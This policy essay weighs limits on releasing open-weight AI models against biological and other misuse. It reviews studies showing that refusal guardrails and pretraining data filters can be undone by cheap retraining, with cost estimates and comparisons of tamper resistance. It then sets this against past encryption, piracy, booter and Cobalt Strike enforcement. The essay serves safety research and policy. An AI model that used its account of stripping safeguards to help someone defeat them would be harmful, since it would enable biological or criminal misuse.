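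The broadest comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American developer Reflection AI published in November with its first open-weight model. The report describes biology tests of Beam and twelve other open models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. The company rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Because the rating is relative, Beam could receive it whether all thirteen models were harmless or all were dangerous. The rating helps a developer decide whether one more release matters, but a government deciding whether to restrict the whole group needs an absolute measure, such as how people using the models perform compared with people using only the internet.

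Beam refuses or redirects 89% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm, but users can remove that behaviour with further training. Reflection AI filtered its training data mainly for duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and plans to add filters for specific harms in later models.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's guardrails exposes none of it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rate filtering as one of the two most important techniques for open weights, along with audits in which testers can modify the model.

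The best-known experiment is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the data for some of them:

1. A program looked for terms associated with biological threats and flagged any document that contained at least two.
2. In the strict version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main training set.
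3. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those that looked harmless.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about threat-related biology, but about as well on everything else. When researchers then trained them on the missing material, they resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens, whereas people can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps.

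The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could read the material directly, so the model might add little. Their questions tested factual knowledge related to biological threats, and making a weapon requires much more than that.

Several later studies tested how hard filtering is to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data as a harmless substitute for dangerous text. In their largest models, restoring the knowledge took up to 13 times as much text after filtering as after "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model to do badly on medical text while it learned everything else. Restoring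 a one-billion-parameter model's medical performance took over 20 times as much text after this training as after filtering alone.

These multiples offer less protection than they suggest because the starting cost is so low. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to retrain a model. Even 20 times that is less than $2,000. The need for text and skill probably stops more people than the price does, but, as with guardrails, one capable person could reverse the filter and share the resulting model with everyone else.

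Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or even reverse, depending on how they set up the retraining. This shows that surviving one kind of attack is poor evidence of surviving others. It doesn't show that filtering is useless, because their runs were short and used one set of questions.

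Filtering out only part of the biology training data may do very little to reduce a model's ability in biology. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model performed as well on biology as its general ability would predict. A regulator that accepted filtering in place of a release limit would therefore need to test the finished model after trying to restore the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove.

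Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate biologists could use. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a possible compromise, in which developers confine sensitive knowledge to certain weights during training and delete those weights before release. One training run then yields a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The researchers tried this method on small models with harmless subjects, such as Spanish, so the method is still some way from use on a leading model.

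### Specialised biological models and their data

Some AI models are trained on protein or genome data instead of text. They help scientists predict how a protein will fold or what a mutation will do, and their developers typically publish the weights. Many are small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, so limits on hosting companies would hardly affect them.

Developers of these models already filter their training data. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without data on viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without many viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this kind of filter by training protein models of different sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predictions about viruses, especially the larger models, and hardly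 affected their other predictions. But retraining the filtered models on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

They suggest controlling access to the models themselves or to the data needed to retrain them. Their results give some support to controlling data. Models trained without data on a particular family of viruses did not generalize to its proteins from those of other families, so keeping a dataset private could keep that ability out of reach. However, most of the relevant protein data is already public, so a control would work best for new, unpublished datasets. The researchers did not release their models, filtered data or retraining code.

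### DNA orders and laboratory skill

A person with a good plan for a biological weapon still needs materials and a working laboratory. Many companies that make custom DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. This screening applies whichever AI model the buyer used, if any. It has gaps, since a buyer needs only one company that doesn't screen and a state can make its own DNA. AI can also find weaknesses in the screening, some of which an international team exposed in *Science* in 2025 and helped fix. Unlike a developer whose model people have already downloaded, a screening company can apply a fix to every later order.

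The following invented example compares a beginner with a group that includes trained scientists. The beginner's planning figures use the AI Security Institute's odds and assume a 20% chance without AI.

| | Beginner | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a workable plan without the model | 20% | 90% |
| Makes a workable plan with the model | 54% | 95% |
| Gets the materials | 30% | 30% |
| Succeeds in the laboratory | 5% | 50% |
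| **Overall chance with the model** | 0.8% | 14% |
| **If a restriction removes the model** | 0.3% | 13.5% |
| **If better screening halves the chance of getting materials** | 0.4% | 7% |

Removing the model cuts the beginner's chance of success by almost two-thirds but the trained group's by only about 5%. Better screening halves both. In this example, screening therefore does more than restricting weights to stop a determined group that already has scientists. The beginner's biggest obstacle is laboratory skill.

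The conclusion depends on the assumption that a model helps the trained group only with planning. If it also raised their success in the laboratory from 50% to 70%, by helping them work out why experiments failed, removing it would cut their overall chance of success by about a third. This is plausible, because the UK AI Security Institute found that models now give better advice on failed experiments than human experts do. But all three trials studied beginners, so they don't show how much a model helps people with laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that high scores on written or computer-based tests may not predict laboratory performance.

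### When export controls slow down the testers

Rules against spreading weapons knowledge can get in the way of testing AI models for it. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that American law treats giving controlled information to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the same American office. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign. The team that exposed the flaws in DNA screening, for example, worked in the United States, Switzerland and Britain.

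A company that wants a British expert to test whether its model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen may need a US export licence. The Commerce Department controls information on many pathogens and toxins but lets companies share some of it with allied countries without a licence. The State Department's rules on military biological agents have almost no such exceptions. A first licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. They can wait for the licence, test less well without foreign experts, or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to run these tests.

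Public information is exempt from export controls, but confidential test results generally are not. The paper recommends that the two departments issue clear guidance and create narrow exceptions for approved testers. It also acknowledges that export controls can encourage testing, since a company may be liable if its public model gives controlled information to foreigners. The paper objects to how the rules apply to testers, so its objection isn't an argument against limiting the release of a model that has failed its tests.

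### What a decisive trial would compare

A trial of whether restricting weights matters would have to compare people who have an open-weight model with people who have whatever a restriction would leave them. The laboratory trial used the internet alone as its comparison, but a blocked user could still turn to a closed model. A better trial would assign people at random to four groups, all with internet access:

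| Group | AI model | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | How much the other groups gain from AI |
| 2 | Closed models with their normal safeguards, plus older open models | What people could do under a restriction |
| 3 | The best open-weight model, without guardrails | How much a restriction would take away, compared with group 2 |
| 4 | The same model trained on filtered data, after an attempt to undo the filter | Whether filtering could replace a restriction |

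The tasks would use harmless organisms, as in the 2025 trial, and independent experts would review the results before publication. The trial should include trained biologists as well as beginners, and some participants should work in teams. If group 3 did no better than group 2, restricting weights would add little protection against people like the participants. If group 3 did much better than group 2 but group 4 did not, filtering would be a less burdensome solution than restricting weights.

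Such a trial would need about 1,280 beginners in four groups, more than eight times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. If 6.6% of one group succeeded, as in the internet group in 2025, about 320 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The trial could be smaller if it measured how many steps each person completed, instead of only whether they finished, or used tasks that more people can finish. Experts had predicted that 12% of the internet group would succeed, almost twice as many as did, so the organisers should run a pilot before settling on a size.

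## Measured results of restricting other digital tools

Nobody has run a trial of that kind on open weights, but researchers have measured what happened when governments and companies restricted other digital goods that people can copy. Most of these restrictions changed some people's behaviour. Blocking many piracy sites at once moved some users to paid services for at least three months. Police raids on sites selling online attacks cut the number of attacks for about six weeks. American export controls kept strong encryption out of ordinary products abroad for most of the 1990s, but hardly hindered anyone who went looking for it.

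### Encryption export controls

Until 1996 the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of some products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped spy agency to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. Netscape, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore came in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

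The controls worked mainly through this default, because most people abroad used the browser they were given. Its encryption was weak enough for a hobbyist to break. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez cracked a 40-bit Netscape session in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A committee of the US National Research Council noted in 1996 that the controls also weakened products sold in the United States, because companies disliked maintaining two versions.

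People who wanted strong encryption could still get it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. Supporters later exported a new version legally by printing its source code in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned back in. An Australian programmer published a free tool, Fortify, that upgraded the export version of Netscape to full-strength encryption.

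The best count from the period is a June 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University. They found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. The survey shows that foreign buyers had alternatives, but it didn't measure how many people used them. Nobody compared similar countries with and without the controls, so the effect of the controls on use is much less certain than the effects in the later cases.

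The government relaxed the rules in stages. At the end of 1996, it moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list and allowed exports of 56-bit encryption by companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cracked a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. By then, American companies were complaining of lost sales, online shops needed secure payments, and the government was fighting Bernstein's free-speech challenge in court. In January 2000, the government let companies export consumer products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

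Some websites still supported the weakened encryption 15 years after the government dropped the controls. In 2015, researchers who discovered a flaw called Logjam found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites accepted export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The controls were therefore still making lawful users less secure.

### Blocking one piracy site or many

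The best-designed study concerns British blocks on websites that offer pirated films and television. Courts ordered the six largest internet providers, with 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. The blocks left the films online, and anyone could still reach them through another pirate site, a copy of a blocked site at a new address, or a VPN.

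Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied people who had let a market research company record their web visits. Every customer of the six providers faced the same blocks, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The researchers instead used the fact that a block matters more to someone who visited the site every day than to someone who never did:

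*Percentage change in a person's visits to paid streaming = change shared by everyone + effect of the block × the person's earlier visits to the blocked sites*

If heavy users of the blocked sites increase their paid streaming more than light users do, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, the block probably caused the difference. For 2014, the researchers had data on 24,620 people over seven months. For the earlier blocks, the company would release only averages for ten groups of users.

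| | May 2012 | November 2013 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites blocked | 1 | 19 | 53 |
| Fall in visits to blocked sites | 80–95% | 80–90% | 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Rose at torrent sites | Fell at file-storage sites, but not at torrent sites | Fell |
| Visits to VPN sites | Rose | Rose | No clear change |
| Paid streaming by affected users | No lasting change | Up 8% | Up 7–12% |

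(Torrent sites help users download files from one another, while file-storage sites hold the films themselves.)

Blocking a single site mostly sent people elsewhere, though they made fewer visits overall. The heaviest users of The Pirate Bay visited it 231 times a month before the block and 12 times a month afterwards. Their visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103 a month, about 41 more than the study's model implies they would have made without the block. Those 41 visits replace less than a fifth of the ones lost. But people can download several films in one visit, and the researchers may have missed some copies of the site at new addresses, so these numbers don't show how many fewer films people pirated.

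Blocking many sites did more, possibly because people found it harder to locate and learn to use a site they trusted, or because a large wave of blocks made them more afraid of the law. Danaher and colleagues favour the first explanation because only file-storage sites lost visitors in 2013, while fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site. Many of the blocked sites were directories of links to films on those storage sites, so losing the directories made the films harder to find.

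Even heavy users of the blocked sites seem to have changed their habits in 2014. Among the 122 people who had visited those sites more than 50 times a month, visits to other pirate sites fell from 179 a month to 62, and visits to paid streaming services rose from 1.0 to 3.2. Some of the fall in piracy was probably a statistical effect, because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next, but that would not explain the rise in paid visits.

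That rise was modest in absolute terms, at 0.16 to 0.25 extra visits to paid services per affected user per month, or about one extra every four to six months. The study followed people for only three months after each block, so they may have gone back to piracy later, once they found new sites. A Carnegie Mellon research programme that receives unrestricted funding from the American film industry supported the work. Later research described in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* also found more legal viewing and mixed effects on pirate sites that remained open, but it didn't settle how long the change lasts.

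Other copyright cases fit the same pattern. When German authorities shut down Kino.to, a popular directory of links, new directories replaced it and legal viewing didn't rise. When the US government closed Megaupload in 2012, it also took down the stored files, and studios' digital film revenues rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. A Swedish law that made it easier to sue file-sharers raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales returned to normal once enforcement weakened.

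### Police raids on attack-for-hire sites

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month to people with no technical skill, such as gamers who want to knock an opponent offline or teenagers disrupting a school exam. Like customers of an AI host, booter customers pay to use someone else's servers.

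The FBI seized 15 booter websites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary fall in attacks. One booter was soon back under a new web address.

Police in several countries tried a larger operation four years later. On December 14, 2022 they seized 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of all those then operating, and on May 5, 2023 they seized 13 more. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, had unusually good data, partly because some of them were helping the police. The team ran the warning page shown at the seized addresses, so it could count the visitors, and it also had four separate records of attacks.

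The December raids drove 23 of the 48 booters out of business for good, and some operators told customers that the work had become too risky. The other 25 came back under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. All 11 booters hit in May returned, half of them within 42 hours. Nine of the 11 had also been hit in December, and they got a newly bought address working faster the second time.

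The number of attacks recovered much sooner than the websites' traffic did. The last column below converts the study's statistical estimates into percentages. These estimates account for trends and seasons, unlike the simple before-and-after counts.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before December 2022 | Weekly attacks just after | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy computers | 45,000 | 25,000 | −39% |
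| AmpPot, a second decoy network | 80,000 | 40,000 | −43% |
| NETSCOUT, a security company (only the type of attack booters mostly sell) | 100,000 | 70,000 | −16% |
| Booters' own published totals | 55 million | 45 million | −13% |

Vu and colleagues estimated that attacks fell 20% to 40% overall and found that the fall lasted at most about six weeks. The raids may not have caused the whole fall, because attacks often dip around Christmas. Two of the four records also showed a significant fall the previous Christmas, when there were no raids. The May raids had no clear effect on attacks in any of the four records.

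A 20% to 40% fall in attacks for six weeks amounts to only 2% to 5% of a year's attacks. An agency that judged the operation by visits to the booters' websites would have reported a lasting success. The effect on attacks was limited partly because the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both raids. New booters also opened, and some customers may have switched to other methods.

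Judged by technical skill, most customers were casual actors. Fewer than 3% of visits to the seized addresses came through a VPN or similar service, even though the visitors were trying to buy something illegal. A quarter of visitors tried at least two seized addresses, so many customers already knew where else to go.

Warning customers may have worked better than closing sites, and it cost far less. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google ads telling people who searched for these services that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks on other countries continued to rise, and the difference disappeared soon after the ads ended. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

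### Unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike

Booter customers are mostly amateurs, but the criminals who use Cobalt Strike include professional ransomware gangs. Fortra sells Cobalt Strike to security companies, which use it to imitate an attacker inside a client's network. Criminals use cracked copies of older versions. Once they get into a victim's computer, they install a small program called Beacon, which receives commands from a server running the rest of the software.

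Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, began a campaign in 2023 against unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's tool for testing network security. They can't delete the software from criminals' own machines, so they target the servers and web addresses that control infected computers. Fortra says the partners seized more than 200 web addresses. In July 2024, a British-led police operation reported 690 suspicious internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them.

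Fortra reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of its Cobalt Strike software seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It did the counting itself and did not explain its method. Because it sells the software, it has an interest in showing that it can keep criminals from using it.

Mandiant, Google's incident investigation company, also found a steep fall in criminal use, but its figures give reason to doubt that the campaign caused it. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the share of Mandiant's investigations each year that involved Beacon. The last column shows what that share would have been if it had kept falling at the rate of 2021 to 2022, before the campaign began.

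| Year | Investigations involving Beacon | If the earlier rate of decline had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | |
| 2021 | 28% | |
| 2022 | 15% | |
| 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| 2024 | 5% | 4% |
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |

On this evidence, the decline was no faster during the campaign than before it. One year is weak evidence of a trend, and the campaign may have sustained a decline that would otherwise have stopped. The figures are also shares of the cases clients brought to Mandiant, so they could fall because other kinds of attack became more common. Still, they give little reason to credit the campaign with the whole 80%.

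Other companies' counts suggest that attackers still use Cobalt Strike widely. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that it was still the dominant security-testing tool on malicious servers. The company's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) reported that it remained among the ten malware families most often submitted for analysis, and that one group of attackers had used it with 13 different software flaws.

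Many attackers have moved to free alternatives. Sliver, an open-source tool that does much the same job, overtook Cobalt Strike in the first half of 2026 as the software most often found on servers controlling infected computers, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Utilize AdaptixC2 for Malicious Payload Delivery* reports that investigators found an affiliate of the Akira ransomware gang using another free tool. Akira's ransomware was the second most common malware in Mandiant's 2025 cases, so criminals are still managing without Cobalt Strike. Fortra's research manager, Bob Erdman, told ITPro that the company had anticipated attackers changing their methods and "that has proven to be true".

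The 80% figure, even if accurate, measures the use of one tool, and nobody has published an estimate of how many break-ins the campaign prevented. It may have prevented some, since attackers lose time and access when a server disappears, and a less familiar tool may work less well for them.

### The four cases compared

| Restriction | Casual users | Determined users | What people switched to | How long the effect lasted |
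|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption export controls | Mostly kept the weak default | Got strong encryption anyway | PGP, foreign products, upgraded browsers | Most of the 1990s for ordinary products |
| Blocking one piracy site | Little change in paid viewing | Visited other pirate sites more | Other torrent sites, VPNs | No lasting rise in paid viewing |
| Blocking 19 or 53 piracy sites | Small rise in paid viewing | Larger rise in paid viewing | Paid services; some VPN use in 2013 | At least three months; nobody measured longer |
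| Raids on attack-for-hire sites | Far fewer visits to the affected services | About half the operators returned the first time, all of them the second | New services, perhaps other methods | About six weeks for attacks |
| Cobalt Strike campaign | Unknown | Many changed tools | Sliver, AdaptixC2 and others | Two years or more for the tool; unknown for attacks |

Restrictions lasted longest where few companies supplied the product and most users accepted what they were given, as with web browsers. Blocking worked better when it covered many sources at once and a good legal substitute was available. Where authorities acted once and then stopped, supply and use generally recovered. These patterns come from a handful of very different cases, so they indicate what might happen with model weights but can't be used to predict numbers.

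### Sources and repeat visits

Taking a model off one website is like blocking only The Pirate Bay. The British results suggest that a distribution limit would be more effective if it covered the main repositories, the simple installation services and the hosts on the same day. It would also have to cover similar models, because someone who can't find one uncensored model will usually use another, just as ransomware gangs switched to Sliver.

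But people who watch pirated films keep looking for new ones and face the block each time, while someone who wants a model needs to find it only once. If 10% of people gave up at each search, about 65% of film viewers would have stopped after ten searches, compared with 10% of people who needed a single download. Small obstacles are therefore likely to stop a smaller share of people seeking models than of people seeking films, unless users keep wanting newer models.

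### Servers and updates

The largest difference is that published weights keep working without a supplier. When police seize a booter's website and servers, its customers can no longer use it to launch attacks. A criminal with a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike keeps the software, but it has to communicate with victims' computers over the internet, where Fortra can look for it. A model that a fraudster runs locally to write messages can't be found this way, because it needs no connection.

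The booter raids are therefore a better guide to limits on hosting than to restrictions on the weights. Police could seize the servers of a host that knowingly sells an uncensored model to criminals. If the results were similar, some hosts would close, others would reopen within days, and misuse would recover within weeks unless the police kept going. An AI host might find it harder to reopen than a booter, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Losing that hardware would hurt a host much more than losing a web address, though a host that rents its servers could rent others.

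Updates matter less for weights than for most software. Fortra keeps adding protections to new versions of Cobalt Strike, which leaves many criminals with old copies that security products recognise. A model's developer can't make an old copy easier to detect by improving the next version. But old weights fall behind newer models, so cutting off new releases would gradually make the copies in circulation less useful to attackers, as long as defenders kept improving.

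### File size and the cost of rebuilding

Encryption software was almost impossible to contain because it was so small. PGP's source code fitted into a set of books, while the weights of Kimi K3, printed at 3,000 characters a page, would fill about 700 million pages. But a 4 GB model is about the size of a high-definition film, and people have shared files of that size for 20 years despite lawsuits and blocks.

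Giant models are more exposed to the kind of action that closed Megaupload, because someone has to store and send such large files. A thousand downloads of K3 would total 1.56 million gigabytes and cost $15,600 at an illustrative price of one cent per gigabyte, which a volunteer might not want to pay. BitTorrent spreads the cost across everyone who downloads the model, but only while enough of them stay connected to share it.

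A limit on releasing model weights could work much better than the encryption controls did if it bound the few developers who can afford to train a leading AI model. Any competent team could write its own encryption from published mathematics, which is how companies in 35 countries came to sell it, but training a leading model costs far more. A limit that bound only American developers would leave foreign suppliers free, as the encryption controls did.

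### Lawful demand

Blocking piracy sites succeeded partly because Netflix and its competitors offered nearly the same thing legally. A company that loses access to an open model can also switch to a legal alternative, but a fraudster has no legal fraud service to switch to. The 7% to 12% rise in paid streaming is therefore better evidence of how lawful AI users would respond than of how criminals would. If a misuser's second choice is another unfiltered model, a study would need to measure how many misusers look for one and how many find it.

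Lawful demand also affects whether other companies help with enforcement. PayPal, Google and the companies that register web addresses have all acted against booters, which hardly anyone has an honest use for. Strong encryption had millions of honest users, and American industry campaigned for years against the controls on it. Open-weight models in general are more like encryption, as the industry letter of July 2026 showed. But services that undress people in photographs have more in common with booters, which is one reason to expect payment companies and app stores to cooperate against them.

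The National Crime Agency's advertisements could be adapted cheaply for AI. A search engine could warn people looking for a nudification tool that making fake nude images of someone may be a crime. Governments could introduce the warnings in some regions first and compare victims' complaints there with those elsewhere. The warnings would reach users whether they planned to run the tool on a website or at home, as long as they searched for it first.

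### Cooperation across borders

Each of these restrictions was weaker outside the country that imposed it. Of the booter addresses seized in the first raid, 88% were registered in the United States, where the FBI could get a court order. The share was 69% in the second raid, although the sample was small. Erdman told Cybersecurity Dive that the addresses seized in the Cobalt Strike campaign were also "generally under U.S. jurisdiction". Unauthorised servers in the United States lasted less than a week on average after detection, compared with less than two weeks worldwide.

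Cooperation was possible in these cases because the governments involved agreed that the activity was criminal. Governments have no such agreement on open weights in general. They already agree that some uses are criminal, including making child abuse images and attacking banks, so they could act together against hosts and websites that specialise in those uses. A foreign government is much less likely to help remove a general-purpose model that its own companies are using lawfully.
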